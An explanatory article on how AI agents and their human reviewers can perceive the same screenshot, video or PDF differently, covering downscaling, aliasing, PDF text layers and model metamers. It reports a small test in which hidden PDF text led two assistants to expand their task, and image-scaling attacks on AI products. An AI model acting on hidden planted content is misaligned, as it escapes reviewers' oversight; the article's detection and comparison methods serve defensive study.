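# When AI systems perceive inputs differently from the humans overseeing them

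## How do an AI agent and its reviewer each come to see the same input?

Perceptual mismatch occurs when an AI model and a person draw different information from nominally the same input. It has become more important in practice with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A computer-use agent, for example, operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The person who checks the agent's work, the reviewer, may step in during the task or look the work over afterwards, and usually opens the screenshots, documents or recordings that the agent worked from.

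A screenshot reaches the agent's model as lists of numbers and reaches the reviewer as light from a monitor. Each route discards part of the image, and the two may discard different parts, so the reviewer's natural assumption that the agent saw the same thing may be wrong.

### From the screen to the model

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how such an agent runs. The model has no direct connection to the desktop and sees it only through what an application sends. The application captures the screen, sends the image to the model and receives a request in return, such as a left click at given coordinates. It then performs the click, captures the screen again, and repeats the process until the model stops requesting actions.

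An image usually changes before the model receives it. These changes are called preprocessing, and for screenshots the main one is resizing. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, models on the company's standard resolution tier accept at most 1,568 units per image, one for each square of 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1920 × 1080 screenshot has to shrink to 1456 × 819. That removes about 42 percent of the pixels and reduces a letter 12 pixels high to 9 pixels. (The high-resolution tier accepts the same screenshot at full size.) The model gives click positions in the coordinates of the smaller image, so the application has to convert them. A click at the centre of the smaller image, (728, 409.5), belongs at (960, 540) on the real screen. An application that doesn't convert will click in the wrong place even when the model has located the button correctly. Resizing can also produce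 aliasing, false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its detail.

The model is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Its language part cannot work on pixels, so a vision encoder converts them first. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 introduction to such models, describes the common design. The encoder treats the image as an ordered sequence of non-overlapping patches and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that each one carries local detail and some information about the whole picture. The results are called visual tokens, and Anthropic's limit applies to the number of these tokens. OpenAI's models also work in patches, and OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* divides a 1024 × 1024 pixel image into a grid of 32 × 32 patches.

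Many models then compress further. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring ones until 256 visual tokens remain. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, which on an ordinary screen can hold a whole icon or a short word. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small trained network that merges each block of 2 × 2 features into one token. Extra connections carry features from three levels of the encoder directly to the early layers of the language model, so detail missing from the merged tokens may still reach it. The number of tokens matters most when the print is small. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) compared several encoder set-ups, and those with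 many visual tokens did best on high-resolution data.

Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens together with the text tokens of the user's instructions and produces the next action. If the text on the screen is too small, Claude can request a zoom, and the application returns one region of the screen at full resolution. The record may therefore contain several images of a single moment on the desktop, all of which were available to the model.

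Text and sound reach the model in other ways. Software splits text into tokens according to its character codes, so the model receives the codes while the reviewer sees the shapes that a font gives them. A PDF can reach the model as extracted text or as pictures of its pages. Software usually converts sound into a map of energy over frequency and time. The hearing models examined in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) start from a cochleagram, a map of this kind modelled on the inner ear. A system can then convert different kinds of input into a common form. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a system with a small network for each kind of input, which maps that input's features into the form of the language model's ordinary input.

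### From the screen to the reviewer

The reviewer starts with a log, where the application that runs the agent stores its screenshots and actions. Anthropic tells developers to review the actions and logs carefully. The same application resizes the screenshots, so its developer decides whether the log keeps the full-size capture, the resized copy sent to the model, or both.

How much of the log the reviewer sees depends on the software that displays it. According to *AgentClick* (2026), which presents a review tool for agents, current systems hide the steps of a run by default and show only the final output. The viewer in *AgentGUI* (2026) shows the steps, separating the model's reasoning from its tool requests and the responses to them, and has further tabs for working files and debug messages. Log viewers more often show everything as one linear sequence of events, a format that *AgentStepper*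 (2026) criticizes. A long run produces many entries, and the reviewer has to divide their time between the screenshots and everything else.

A monitor then displays the image by mixing only red, green and blue light, so it does not reproduce the light that a real object would send to the eye. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) explain in *Psychophysics* that the human retina has three classes of cone cell, so a fourth primary colour would add nothing the viewer could use. Colour screens work only because people cannot tell certain physically different lights apart.

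The eye takes in the screen very unevenly. The fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, covers 1 percent or less of the retina but accounts for half of the visual cortex, according to the review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, adults could make out a gap of 2.32 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 2.5 degrees from the point of gaze. At 15 degrees, about 16 centimetres away on a screen at arm's length, the gap had to be five times as wide. Neighbouring objects in the periphery, such as the icons in a toolbar, also interfere with one another, an effect known as crowding.

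People can also look straight at something without noticing it. In inattentional blindness, people busy with a demanding task miss large, visible objects that they did not expect. In a simulated traffic stop described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, about 58 percent of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. Change blindness, the difficulty of spotting a difference between two pictures when something briefly interrupts the view, is an even bigger problem for people who read logs. The standard demonstration, as described in *The hazards of perception*, shows one picture, a blank screen, then an altered picture. Paging from one screenshot to the next can create similar conditions.

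A reviewer sees sharply in only one small part of the visual field, looks with a task in mind, and has a list to get through, so the reviewer's view is not a gold standard.

### What seeing the input lets a reviewer conclude

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for 1,250 euros and pays 1,280. The reviewer opens the screenshot the agent was given, reads 1,250, and assumes the agent read the same figure and went wrong afterwards, perhaps in copying it. If resizing had blurred the 5 into something close to an 8, the reviewer will tighten the instructions about copying figures, and the error will return with the next piece of small print. Or the invoice may list a 30-euro handling fee in grey so pale that the reviewer misses it, while the agent picks it up. The agent then had a reason to pay 1,280, but the reviewer blames carelessness.

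Some checks work even when the agent and its reviewer see the input differently. To compare the payment with the invoice, the reviewer only has to read the invoice correctly, and does not need to know how the model arrived at its figure. The two need a shared view when the reviewer wants to know why the agent did something, whether it will do it again, or whether a correct payment was correct by luck. Even then, their views only have to agree on whatever is relevant to the action, such as the digits of a sum or the label on a button.

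To work out when a reviewer can look at the input and tell what the agent acted on, we need to define more exactly what it means for two inputs to be "the same" to a person or to a model.

### Four sets of stimuli

A stimulus is anything an observer can perceive, here an image or a sound. Feather and colleagues start from one reference stimulus, call it *r*, and consider four sets of stimuli around it:

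- P contains every stimulus that a person puts in the same category as *r*.
- P₀ contains every stimulus that a person cannot tell apart from *r*. Those that differ physically from *r* are its human metamers.
- M contains every stimulus for which the model gives the same answer as for *r*.
- M₀ contains every stimulus that produces the same activations as *r* at a chosen stage of the model, activations being the numbers that the stage passes on. Those that differ from *r* are its model metamers. In experiments the match is very close, not perfect.

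P₀ lies inside P, and M₀ lies inside M, because a model that computes the same numbers for two inputs at one stage will also give the same answer for both. This holds only if no connection bypasses that stage, so Feather and colleagues used stages where all branches of a network meet. The output of Qwen3-VL's final merger alone would not qualify, because the extra connections bypass it.

An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a system's response unchanged. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes this using pre-images. If a network's first *i* layers compute F*ᵢ*, the pre-image of *r* is the set of all inputs *x* with F*ᵢ*(*x*) = F*ᵢ*(*r*), which is the same set as M₀. This set grows whenever a step sends different inputs to the same output. For example, Gemma 3 averages sixteen patch vectors into one token, so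 any two groups of sixteen with the same average produce the same token, and no later layer can tell them apart.

Some invariance is useful. A listener, for example, needs to recognize the same word in different voices. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish "nuisance" changes to an input, which don't affect how a person classifies it, from "semantic" changes, which do. A model should be invariant to nuisance changes and responsive to semantic ones, and it can fail at either.

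The model fails by excess sensitivity when some stimulus lies in P₀ but outside M, meaning that people cannot tell it from *r* but the model gives a different answer. Feather and colleagues define adversarial examples this way, but most of the literature uses a looser test. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a changed answer, f(*x*) ≠ f(*r*), for an input within a small numerical distance, ‖*x* − *r*‖ ≤ ε. The paper points out that this test assumes so small a change never alters the category a person would choose.

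Excess invariance is the opposite failure, in which a stimulus lies in M₀ but outside P. The model's activations match those for *r*, but people see a different kind of thing or nothing they recognize. Feather and colleagues generated model metamers for many vision and hearing networks, and people often could not recognize them.

Freedom from both failures takes two conditions, that P₀ lie inside M and that M₀ lie inside P. Neither implies the other.

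### A toy example

Let a stimulus consist of three numbers: x₁, the brightness of a button; x₂, its colour; and x₃, the strength of a pixel pattern too faint for anyone to see. A person perceives x₁ and x₂. The model computes

m = x₁ + 10·x₃

and clicks the button if m is greater than 2. Start from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, which gives m = 1 and no click. Now change x₂ from 1 to 5. The button turns from grey to red in front of the reviewer, and m is still 1. Put x₂ back and raise x₃ by 0.2 instead. Nothing changes on the screen, m rises by 2 to 3, and the agent clicks.

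An engineer who learns of the faint pattern can set the weight on x₃ to zero, which leaves m = x₁. No invisible change moves the output any more. The colour of the button still has no effect on it, though, so if red means "do not press", the repaired model is as blind to the warning as before. Other versions of the model show that the two failures can occur together, singly or not at all:

| What the model computes | Visible changes with no effect on it | Invisible changes that affect it |
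|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 10·x₃ | yes, such as any change in x₂ | yes, any change in x₃ |
| x₁ | yes, any change in x₂ | none |
| x₁, x₂ and 10·x₃ as separate outputs | none | yes, any change in x₃ |
| x₁ and x₂ as separate outputs | none | none |

The toy system is easier to study than real systems in one respect. Its invisible quantity has its own name and weight, and one can switch it off without changing anything else.

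### Finding out what people can tell apart

Researchers can compute a model's activations and search for stimuli that produce matching ones. Nobody has comparable access to a person's internal responses, so researchers have to infer the sets P and P₀ from behaviour. Psychophysics is the experimental measurement of how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus. Its basic unit is the threshold, the lowest level of a stimulus at which an observer reaches a set level of performance. The corresponding quantity for telling two stimuli apart is the just-noticeable difference.

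Hexley and colleagues explain that asking people whether they see something introduces response bias, because one observer may say yes at the faintest hint and another only when certain, even if their eyesight is equally good. A forced-choice task avoids this problem. The experimenter presents the stimulus in one of several places or time intervals and asks which one it was, and observers who don't know must guess.

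An observer who guesses among *k* equally likely options is right 1/*k* of the time, which is called the chance level. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* gives the standard formula for the expected score, γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F, where γ is the chance level, λ is the rate of careless slips, and F is the share of trials on which the observer perceives the target. With two options and no slips, an observer who perceives the target half the time scores 75 percent. Hanover College's teaching demonstration *Forced Choice* therefore sets the threshold at 75 percent rather than 50.

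The number of options affects how to interpret a recognition score. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort images into 16 categories, where chance is 6.25 percent, and to pick spoken words from a list of 793, where it is about 0.13 percent. They used categories instead of asking whether two stimuli seemed identical because people can spot differences that are irrelevant to the task a model was trained for. Someone who recognizes a quarter of the items and guesses blindly at the rest would score about 30 percent on the images and 25 percent on the words. Informed guesses can raise scores further. Feather and colleagues note that people can beat chance on the 16 categories even when an image is severely distorted. A viewer who uses a patch of colour to rule out eight categories and guesses among the rest will score 12.5 percent, twice the chance level, without recognizing anything.

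## When does the model receive something other than what the reviewer sees?

Every observer in a forced-choice experiment gets the same stimulus, but an AI agent and its human reviewer may not. Before an input reaches the model, software may shrink an image, drop most of a video's frames, or extract a document's text without its layout. The reviewer usually opens the original. A better model wouldn't fix this difference in information, because it arises before the model processes the input.

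### What a smaller image can hold

Shrinking an image means describing it with fewer measurements, or samples. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem sets a limit on how much detail a given number of samples can hold. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, apply it to image scaling:

f_T ≥ 2·f_max

Here f_max is the number of times the finest pattern in the image repeats over a given distance, and f_T is the number of samples taken over that distance. A striped pattern, for example, needs at least two samples per repeat, one for the dark stripe and one for the light. With fewer, two different images can produce the same samples.

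A reviewer might see an image made of one-pixel-wide columns, alternately black (value 0) and white (value 255), while the model receives a copy at half the width. The pattern repeats every two pixels, so halving the width leaves one sample per repeat, half of what the theorem requires. If the software keeps every second column, it keeps only the black ones, and the model receives a solid black rectangle. The rectangle would be white if the stripes started one pixel further to the right. If the software averages each pair of neighbouring columns first, every pixel becomes (0 + 255)/2 = 127.5, a medium grey, wherever the stripes begin.

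Keeping every third column is worse in a way, because the result looks fine. The software picks a black column, then a white one, then a black one, so the model receives crisp stripes. But each stripe now stands for three columns of the original, so the pattern is three times as coarse as the real one. This is called aliasing, and it can't be detected from the small image alone. Averaging three columns at a time doesn't fully remove it, because the averages alternate between 85 and 170, which leaves the false stripes at a third of their contrast.

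### Why it helps to filter first

Averaging before sampling is a simple low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and suppresses fine ones. Quiring and colleagues trace the problem with unfiltered scaling to how the software picks pixels. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted sum of the original pixels inside a window of width σ. The software moves the window β pixels at a time, where β is the ratio of the old image width to the new one, so it skips some pixels whenever σ is smaller than β. If σ and β are each the same horizontally and vertically, the software uses at most (σ/β)² of the pixels.

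Suppose preprocessing shrinks an image to a third of its width and height. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the crudest method, has a window one pixel wide, so it uses at most 1/9 of the original pixels. Changes confined to the unused pixels don't affect the model's input, however obvious they are to the reviewer. This invariance comes entirely from the preprocessing. Bilinear scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, had a fixed window of two pixels in the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow, two common machine learning libraries, that Quiring and colleagues inspected. At the same reduction, it uses at most 4/9 of the original pixels.

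The remedy is to let the window grow with the reduction, so that σ is at least as large as β and every pixel counts. Area scaling does this in its simplest form, by giving all the pixels in the window equal weight. Quiring and colleagues found it in OpenCV, in TensorFlow and in a third library, Pillow, which also widened its windows for every other method except nearest-neighbour. Those versions are now several years old, so a developer has to check the ones in use. (Networks that shrink their own internal maps can alias too.)

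Filtering takes longer because the software has to process every pixel, and the blur may remove structure that the model needs to recognize an object. A filter also can't keep detail that doesn't fit in the smaller image. The detail is missing rather than false, which is usually the better error. Someone who opens the reduced file and finds a grey smear can tell that something unreadable was there, but would have no reason to suspect a clean black rectangle.

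The choice of resizing filter may not matter much for ordinary screenshots. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes internal tests in which several common resizing methods produced identical results, while images above the size limit made clicks markedly less accurate. Those tests only covered clicking, though, and the results may not apply to reading small print, which is smaller than buttons.

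### What the size limits do to small print

Suppose an application reduces a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280. Everything shrinks by a factor of three, so a letter or digit 12 pixels high becomes 4 pixels high. The digit 8 needs at least five rows of pixels to separate its three horizontal strokes and the two gaps between them. With four rows, some of the strokes and gaps merge, and an 8 may differ from a 6 or a 9 only in a few shades of grey. Anthropic gives a similar example of a 16-pixel checkbox that shrinks to about 5 pixels. If its border is one pixel thick, nine pixels are left to show whether it is ticked.

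People with such dense screens often enlarge everything, so 12-pixel letters look small to the reviewer too. But the reviewer can zoom in on the full-size capture, while the model can do so only if the application gives it a way to zoom.

How much a model loses depends on the developer, the model and the settings. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude 4.7 and later models accept images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and the others keep to the lower limits of the standard tier. OpenAI lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" fits the image into 512 × 512 pixels, "high" allows 2,500 patches, and "original" leaves the size alone up to 65,535 pixels a side, although the service rejects images of more than 30,000 patches. Applied to a screenshot of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, these rules give:

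| Setting | Size the model receives | Height of a 12-pixel letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3,840 × 2,160 | 12 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution models | 2,576 × 1,449 | 8 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2,100 × 1,180 | 6.6 pixels |
| Claude, standard models | 1,456 × 819 | 4.6 pixels |
| Any model, if the application resizes to 1,280 × 720 | 1,280 × 720 | 4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 1.6 pixels |

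Google's *Media resolution* lists a default limit of 1,120 tokens for a still image with Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. The highest setting raises this to 2,240, and Google recommends that setting for computer use.

The default level of image detail can change without any change to the application. If a developer doesn't set a level, OpenAI uses "high" for GPT-5.4, which limits images to 2,048 pixels a side, and "original" for GPT-6 Astra. After an upgrade, the same program sends a sharper image, and a reviewer who compares old runs with new ones may attribute the whole improvement to a more capable model.

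The reduction can also happen without notice. In May 2026 Anthropic warned developers that the service "silently downscaled" screenshots over the limit. Anthropic says the service now rejects oversized screenshots from the computer-use and browser-use tools, so the application has to shrink them itself. It still shrinks other large images automatically unless the developer asks for an error instead.

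Heavy JPEG compression can also make text hard to read, and Anthropic advises developers to inspect the images they actually send. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive an image's metadata, such as the date a camera stores in the file, and OpenAI's models don't process the original file name either. If an agent using an OpenAI model pays an invoice saved as "invoice_OLD_do_not_pay.png", the reviewer will see a warning in the file name that the model didn't receive.

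### What happens between frames

Video is also sampled over time. Gemini models receive one frame per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding*, so they get only one of every 30 frames from a recording at 30 frames per second. Google warns that the model may miss details during rapid motion or quick scene changes. Developers can set a higher rate.

An error message that stays on the screen for 0.4 seconds has about a 40 percent chance of appearing in one of the sampled frames. Repeating events are a bigger problem because the samples can misrepresent them. If a warning lamp on a recorded control panel blinks once a second, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle, so the lamp looks either permanently lit or permanently dark, just as the stripes turned solid black or solid white. If it blinks nine times in ten seconds, the samples show it blinking once in ten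 seconds. In both cases, a reviewer playing the same file sees the alarm blinking at its actual rate.

The video frames that do arrive are coarser than still images. Google gives each frame 70 tokens by default, a sixteenth of what a still image gets, and recommends 280 when a video contains dense text or small details. Google's default mode also reduces audio to a single channel, so the model cannot use the left and right of a stereo recording to tell two speakers apart. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated image.

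Several recent Gemini models have an alternative mode in which the model chooses what to load from a video. It can start with the transcript, then request frames from the stretch that seems relevant, at whatever rate and resolution suits the question. Google reports that this mode uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos and improves answers by about 7 percent. The model is more likely to have examined the right moment closely, but a reviewer can't assume that two answers about the same video are based on the same frames. The response records each request to load material, but in Google's sample response these entries don't show which seconds of the video were loaded.

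A computer-use agent works from screenshots and has the same problem, with longer gaps between images. In the loop OpenAI describes, the model can request a batch of actions, and the application returns one screenshot when the batch is finished. Say an agent types an address, presses Enter and clicks "Send", and for two seconds the mail program shows a notice that the recipient is outside the company. The notice is gone by the time the application captures the screen. A reviewer watching a screen recording will think the agent ignored a warning, while one reading the log of screenshots won't know the warning appeared.

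A screenshot can leave out things that are visible on the screen. Anthropic notes that certain drop-down menus belong to the operating system, so a capture of the browser window doesn't include them. Someone sitting at the computer can see the menu but the agent can't, so the agent seems to be failing at a simple task.

### When the text and the page disagree

A single document file can contain two versions of its content. A PDF holds instructions for drawing each page and, separately, text that software can search and copy. The two usually match, but the format doesn't require it. Many scanned documents, for example, have a text layer produced by character-recognition software, which makes mistakes, so a page may show 1,250 euros while the text layer contains 1,280.

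Current systems generally give the model both an image of each PDF page and the text extracted from it. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes how the service converts the pages to images and supplies the text alongside them. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models that can process images, and Google also passes on the text embedded in a PDF. A reviewer using a PDF viewer normally sees only the rendered page.

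The model may receive less than the reviewer sees when a file is a long PDF or another type of document. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app gives the model the text, charts and pictures in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding a one-page appendix to a 100-page report would therefore prevent the model from seeing any of its charts. The app also extracts only the text from Word files and other documents that aren't PDFs, and OpenAI does the same with Word and PowerPoint files. If a slide consists of a title and a graph, the model receives only the title. OpenAI recommends converting such files to PDF first.

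For spreadsheets OpenAI's service reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary generated by a model. If someone asks for the largest payment in a ledger of 4,000 rows, the model works from a quarter of the rows and a summary, while the reviewer scrolls through the whole thing. (For detailed analysis OpenAI points developers to a tool that lets the model run programs on the file.)

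A web page can lose the information that its appearance carries before it reaches the model. When a developer passes an HTML file to Gemini as a document, the model receives plain text, and Google says that charts, tags and formatting are lost. If a shop page shows an old price of 80 euros, crossed out, next to the new price of 60, the model receives both numbers without the strikethrough. An agent that browses live pages may work from screenshots, text or both, depending on which tools the developer gives it, according to OpenAI. A reviewer who wants to know what the agent received at a given step has to find out which tool it used.

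Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested what two AI assistants do when the text layer of a PDF contains material that doesn't appear on the page. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz with five problems, a worked example and an optional challenge, and checked that their pages looked the same. The second version had extra material in the text layer, including a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each got one version per session, with the same request for a complete answer sheet and no hint that anything was hidden.

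Both assistants correctly solved the sixth problem in the altered version (t = 3 or t = 8), and neither added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version. Claude wrote that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes addressed to an AI as content and not as instructions, but then solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text also contained requests unrelated to algebra, such as one for the solver's identity, and neither assistant visibly complied with those.

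Howard acknowledges that this is a tiny experiment. Each of the two assistants ran once with each version, producing four answer sheets in all, and the experiment did not control how either system processed the PDF. It shows that hidden text can reach current assistants and expand the task they carry out, which fits with how the developers describe their handling of PDFs, but it can't show how often this happens.

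The assistant read the file correctly, but the reviewer saw only part of it. A reviewer who compared the answer sheet with the printed quiz would probably conclude that the assistant had made up a question. This mismatch was easy to notice because an answer to a question missing from the printed quiz stands out, and both assistants explained where it came from. If the extra text had only changed a figure in one of the visible problems, there would have been much less to notice.

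### Finding the gaps by comparing files

People can also exploit these gaps deliberately. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that attackers could exploit the difference between an original image and its reduced copy in several commercial AI products. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* that a single image file can display differently in different viewers, so moderation services and agents can act on a different picture from the one a person sees.

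All these gaps, accidental or deliberate, arise before the model runs, so anyone who has the files can look for them. For a resized screenshot, a reviewer can open the copy that went to the model and check whether the small print is still legible. If nobody kept that copy, the reviewer can make a close substitute. For example, Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact dimensions of an image after its service shrinks it, although the pixels also depend on the resizing filter. For a video in Google's default mode, a reviewer can extract one frame per second and check whether the warning appears in any of them. For a PDF, a program can compare the extracted text with the text that character recognition finds on the rendered page. That comparison would have revealed Howard's sixth problem before either assistant received the quiz.

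Deliberate changes to an image can leave traces. The methods in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) search for these traces in the image itself, so they don't depend on which model receives the image.

Incomplete logs are usually the practical obstacle to comparing the original image with the version the model received. If the log holds only the original, someone has to reconstruct the processed version from published rules, and those rules change. A developer can avoid most of this work by shrinking images before sending them, storing the exact files sent (which would also make it possible to show reviewers a preview), and having the service reject oversized images instead of resizing them. The comparison then requires only the two files and a program that can open them, not access to the model's weights or activations.

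## What can look the same to a model but different to people?

A model may receive exactly the same pixels as the reviewer and still discard a difference that any person would notice. Comparing files won't reveal this loss, and logs don't record it, so researchers construct inputs that a model processes alike and ask people what they see. The method comes from the study of human vision, which also discards information.

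### Metamers in human vision

Colour matching is the classic example. A full description of a light lists its energy at every wavelength, but each of the eye's three classes of cone adds all that energy up into a single response:

Rᵢ = Σ sᵢ(λ)·E(λ)

Here E(λ) is the light's energy at wavelength λ, sᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of cone class *i* to that wavelength, and the sum runs over all visible wavelengths. Two lights with the same R₁, R₂ and R₃ look identical, even if their spectra differ. For example, a mixture of pure red and pure green light can match a pure yellow light that has no energy at either of those wavelengths.

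The 2011 Freeman–Simoncelli model extends the idea to pictures seen in peripheral vision. In the model, the visual system keeps only averages of local features away from the point of gaze, taken over regions that widen with distance from that point. The scale factor is a region's width divided by its distance from the point of gaze, so at a scale factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees away is 5 degrees wide. Researchers can use the model to generate images that have the same averages as a photograph but are scrambled in the periphery. In the original experiment, people who kept their gaze on the centre couldn't tell two such images apart at scale factors up to about 0.5. In V2, the second area of the visual cortex, receptive fields (the patches of the visual field to which single neurons respond) widen with distance from the point of gaze at about the same rate. Many researchers took this as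 evidence that people see the periphery as a kind of texture.

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The observers had compared generated images only with each other, not with the original photograph. Two patches of white noise with the brightness and contrast of a street scene are hard to tell apart, but both are easy to distinguish from the scene itself. Wallis's team showed people three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time. At a scale factor of 0.5, every participant distinguished originals from generated images at a rate well above chance.

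The result also depended on what the photograph showed. People could not tell photographs full of grass, gravel or fur from their generated versions up to a scale factor of about 0.36. For photographs with faces, text or buildings, the estimate was 0.22, and two of these were easy to tell from their generated versions even at 0.25, the smallest scale factor the team could produce. A general limit on human vision has to hold for every image, so the photographs with the lowest values matter most. Screenshots contain text and sharp edges, so they are more like these photographs than like photographs of gravel.

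Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, built an image generator that receives sharp detail from where a viewer looked and only coarse information about everything else. Viewers judged some of the altered scenes it produced to be the same as the original. A reviewer who has glanced at a few parts of a screenshot may similarly miss changes elsewhere.

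### How to make a model metamer

With a model, researchers can work from the activations directly. Feather and colleagues used this procedure for images and sounds:

1. Give the model a natural stimulus and record A, its activations at the chosen stage.
2. Replace the stimulus with white noise and record A′, the activations at the same stage.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and work out how a small change in each pixel or sound sample would affect it.
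4. Adjust the whole input slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the model itself unchanged, and repeat until the mismatch is close to zero.

For example, a model might have two input pixels and one stage that adds their values, a = x₁ + x₂. The reference image is (3, 1), bright on the left and dark on the right, so a = 4. The procedure starts from noise, here (0, 2), which gives a = 2. Raising either pixel reduces the mismatch equally fast, so the procedure raises both by 1 and stops at (1, 3), where a = 4. The activation now matches the reference image's, but the bright pixel is on the right instead of the left.

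The difference between the two pixels is exactly what it was in the noise, because this model doesn't respond to it. Real networks have many nonlinear stages, which makes the adjustments more complicated, but the procedure still has no mechanism for removing the parts of the noise that a stage doesn't respond to. This makes noise a useful starting point, since starting from another photograph would bias the result towards whatever it showed.

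The procedure can stall before it reaches a match, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it passed two checks. On three separate measures, its activations had to be far more similar to the reference's than the activations for random pairs of natural stimuli were to each other. The model also had to put the metamer in the same category as the reference. Correlations between the matched activations were typically close to 1, and the small remaining variation didn't predict which metamers people could recognize.

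Because each stage works only from the output of the previous one, a match at one stage carries through to all later stages, as long as no connection bypasses it. Earlier stages can still differ, and usually do. Real matches are only approximate, and a later stage could in principle magnify a small difference, so the check on the model's final answer is still necessary.

### What people see and hear in model metamers

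In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues found that people recognized metamers from the early layers of image and sound networks but not those from deep layers. In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested ten visual models with standard training and two hearing models, with about 20 participants per experiment.

In the image task, a participant saw a natural image or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories. In the sound task, the participant heard a two-second clip and typed the word spoken in the middle, from the list of 793. The score, called metamer recognizability, was how often people assigned a metamer to the category of the stimulus it was matched to. Comparing every answer with the original avoids the gap that Wallis's team found in the peripheral-vision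 experiment.

Metamers from the early stages of most models closely resembled the original, and people recognized them. People recognized fewer of the metamers from later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages, while the models still recognized the metamers as well as they recognized natural stimuli. This gap widened towards the later stages in all ten visual models. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise. People's answers to the late-stage images also showed no reliable pattern, such as consistently labeling dog metamers as cats.

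Noise in the starting image doesn't seem to fully explain why people struggle to recognize these images. Feather and colleagues tried other optimization methods, and people still recognized the images poorly. They also added a penalty for rough, noisy images when generating metamers for AlexNet, an early image classifier. These metamers were easier to recognize, but still much harder than natural images. Forcing the images to look smoother also weakens the test, because it adds information that the model's activations don't contain.

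Training on labelled images might also be responsible, since people learn to see mostly without labels. Self-supervised models learn without them, by giving similar encodings to different versions of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. Feather and colleagues compared four such models with models of the same architecture trained on labels. People were better at recognizing metamers from the intermediate stages of some of the self-supervised models, but their recognition of metamers from the final stages again approached chance.

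Another possible cause is texture bias, the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture where people rely on shape. A classifier might label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Researchers can reduce this bias by training on stylized images, which keep the shapes in photographs but take their textures from paintings. But people found the metamers of two models trained this way just as hard to recognize as those of the standard models.

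### Why models disagree with one another

Feather and colleagues note that many different functions can fit the same training data, and training selects only one of them. Suppose every delete button in a training set is red and has a picture of a bin on it, and no other button is red. A network could get every answer right by responding only to the colour or only to the picture. If it responds only to the colour, a red button with a picture of a floppy disk will produce the same activations as a delete button, although any user can see the difference. This is the excess invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues describe.

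If each network learns its own shortcuts, other networks should fail to recognize its metamers, just as people do. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each model's metamers to all the others. Twenty-eight other models generally failed to recognize metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Across 219 stages of visual models and 144 stages of hearing models, other models mostly recognized the same metamers that people did, with correlations of at least 0.86 for both senses. So one model often discards information that other models keep, and the task doesn't require discarding it.

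Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, ran a larger comparison between models, without human judgments. They used each of 80 image classifiers, from 15 families of related designs, to predict brain activity recorded from people looking at photographs. They then generated 9,000 images, each made to match a photograph in the brain activity that one family predicted. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means predictions as far apart as for two unrelated photographs, the average error was 0.09 within the same family and 0.41 in other families. Some of this gap is inevitable because the images were optimized for that family. But the pattern across the other families was stable from one set of photographs to another, so a model's design affects which differences between images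 it ignores.

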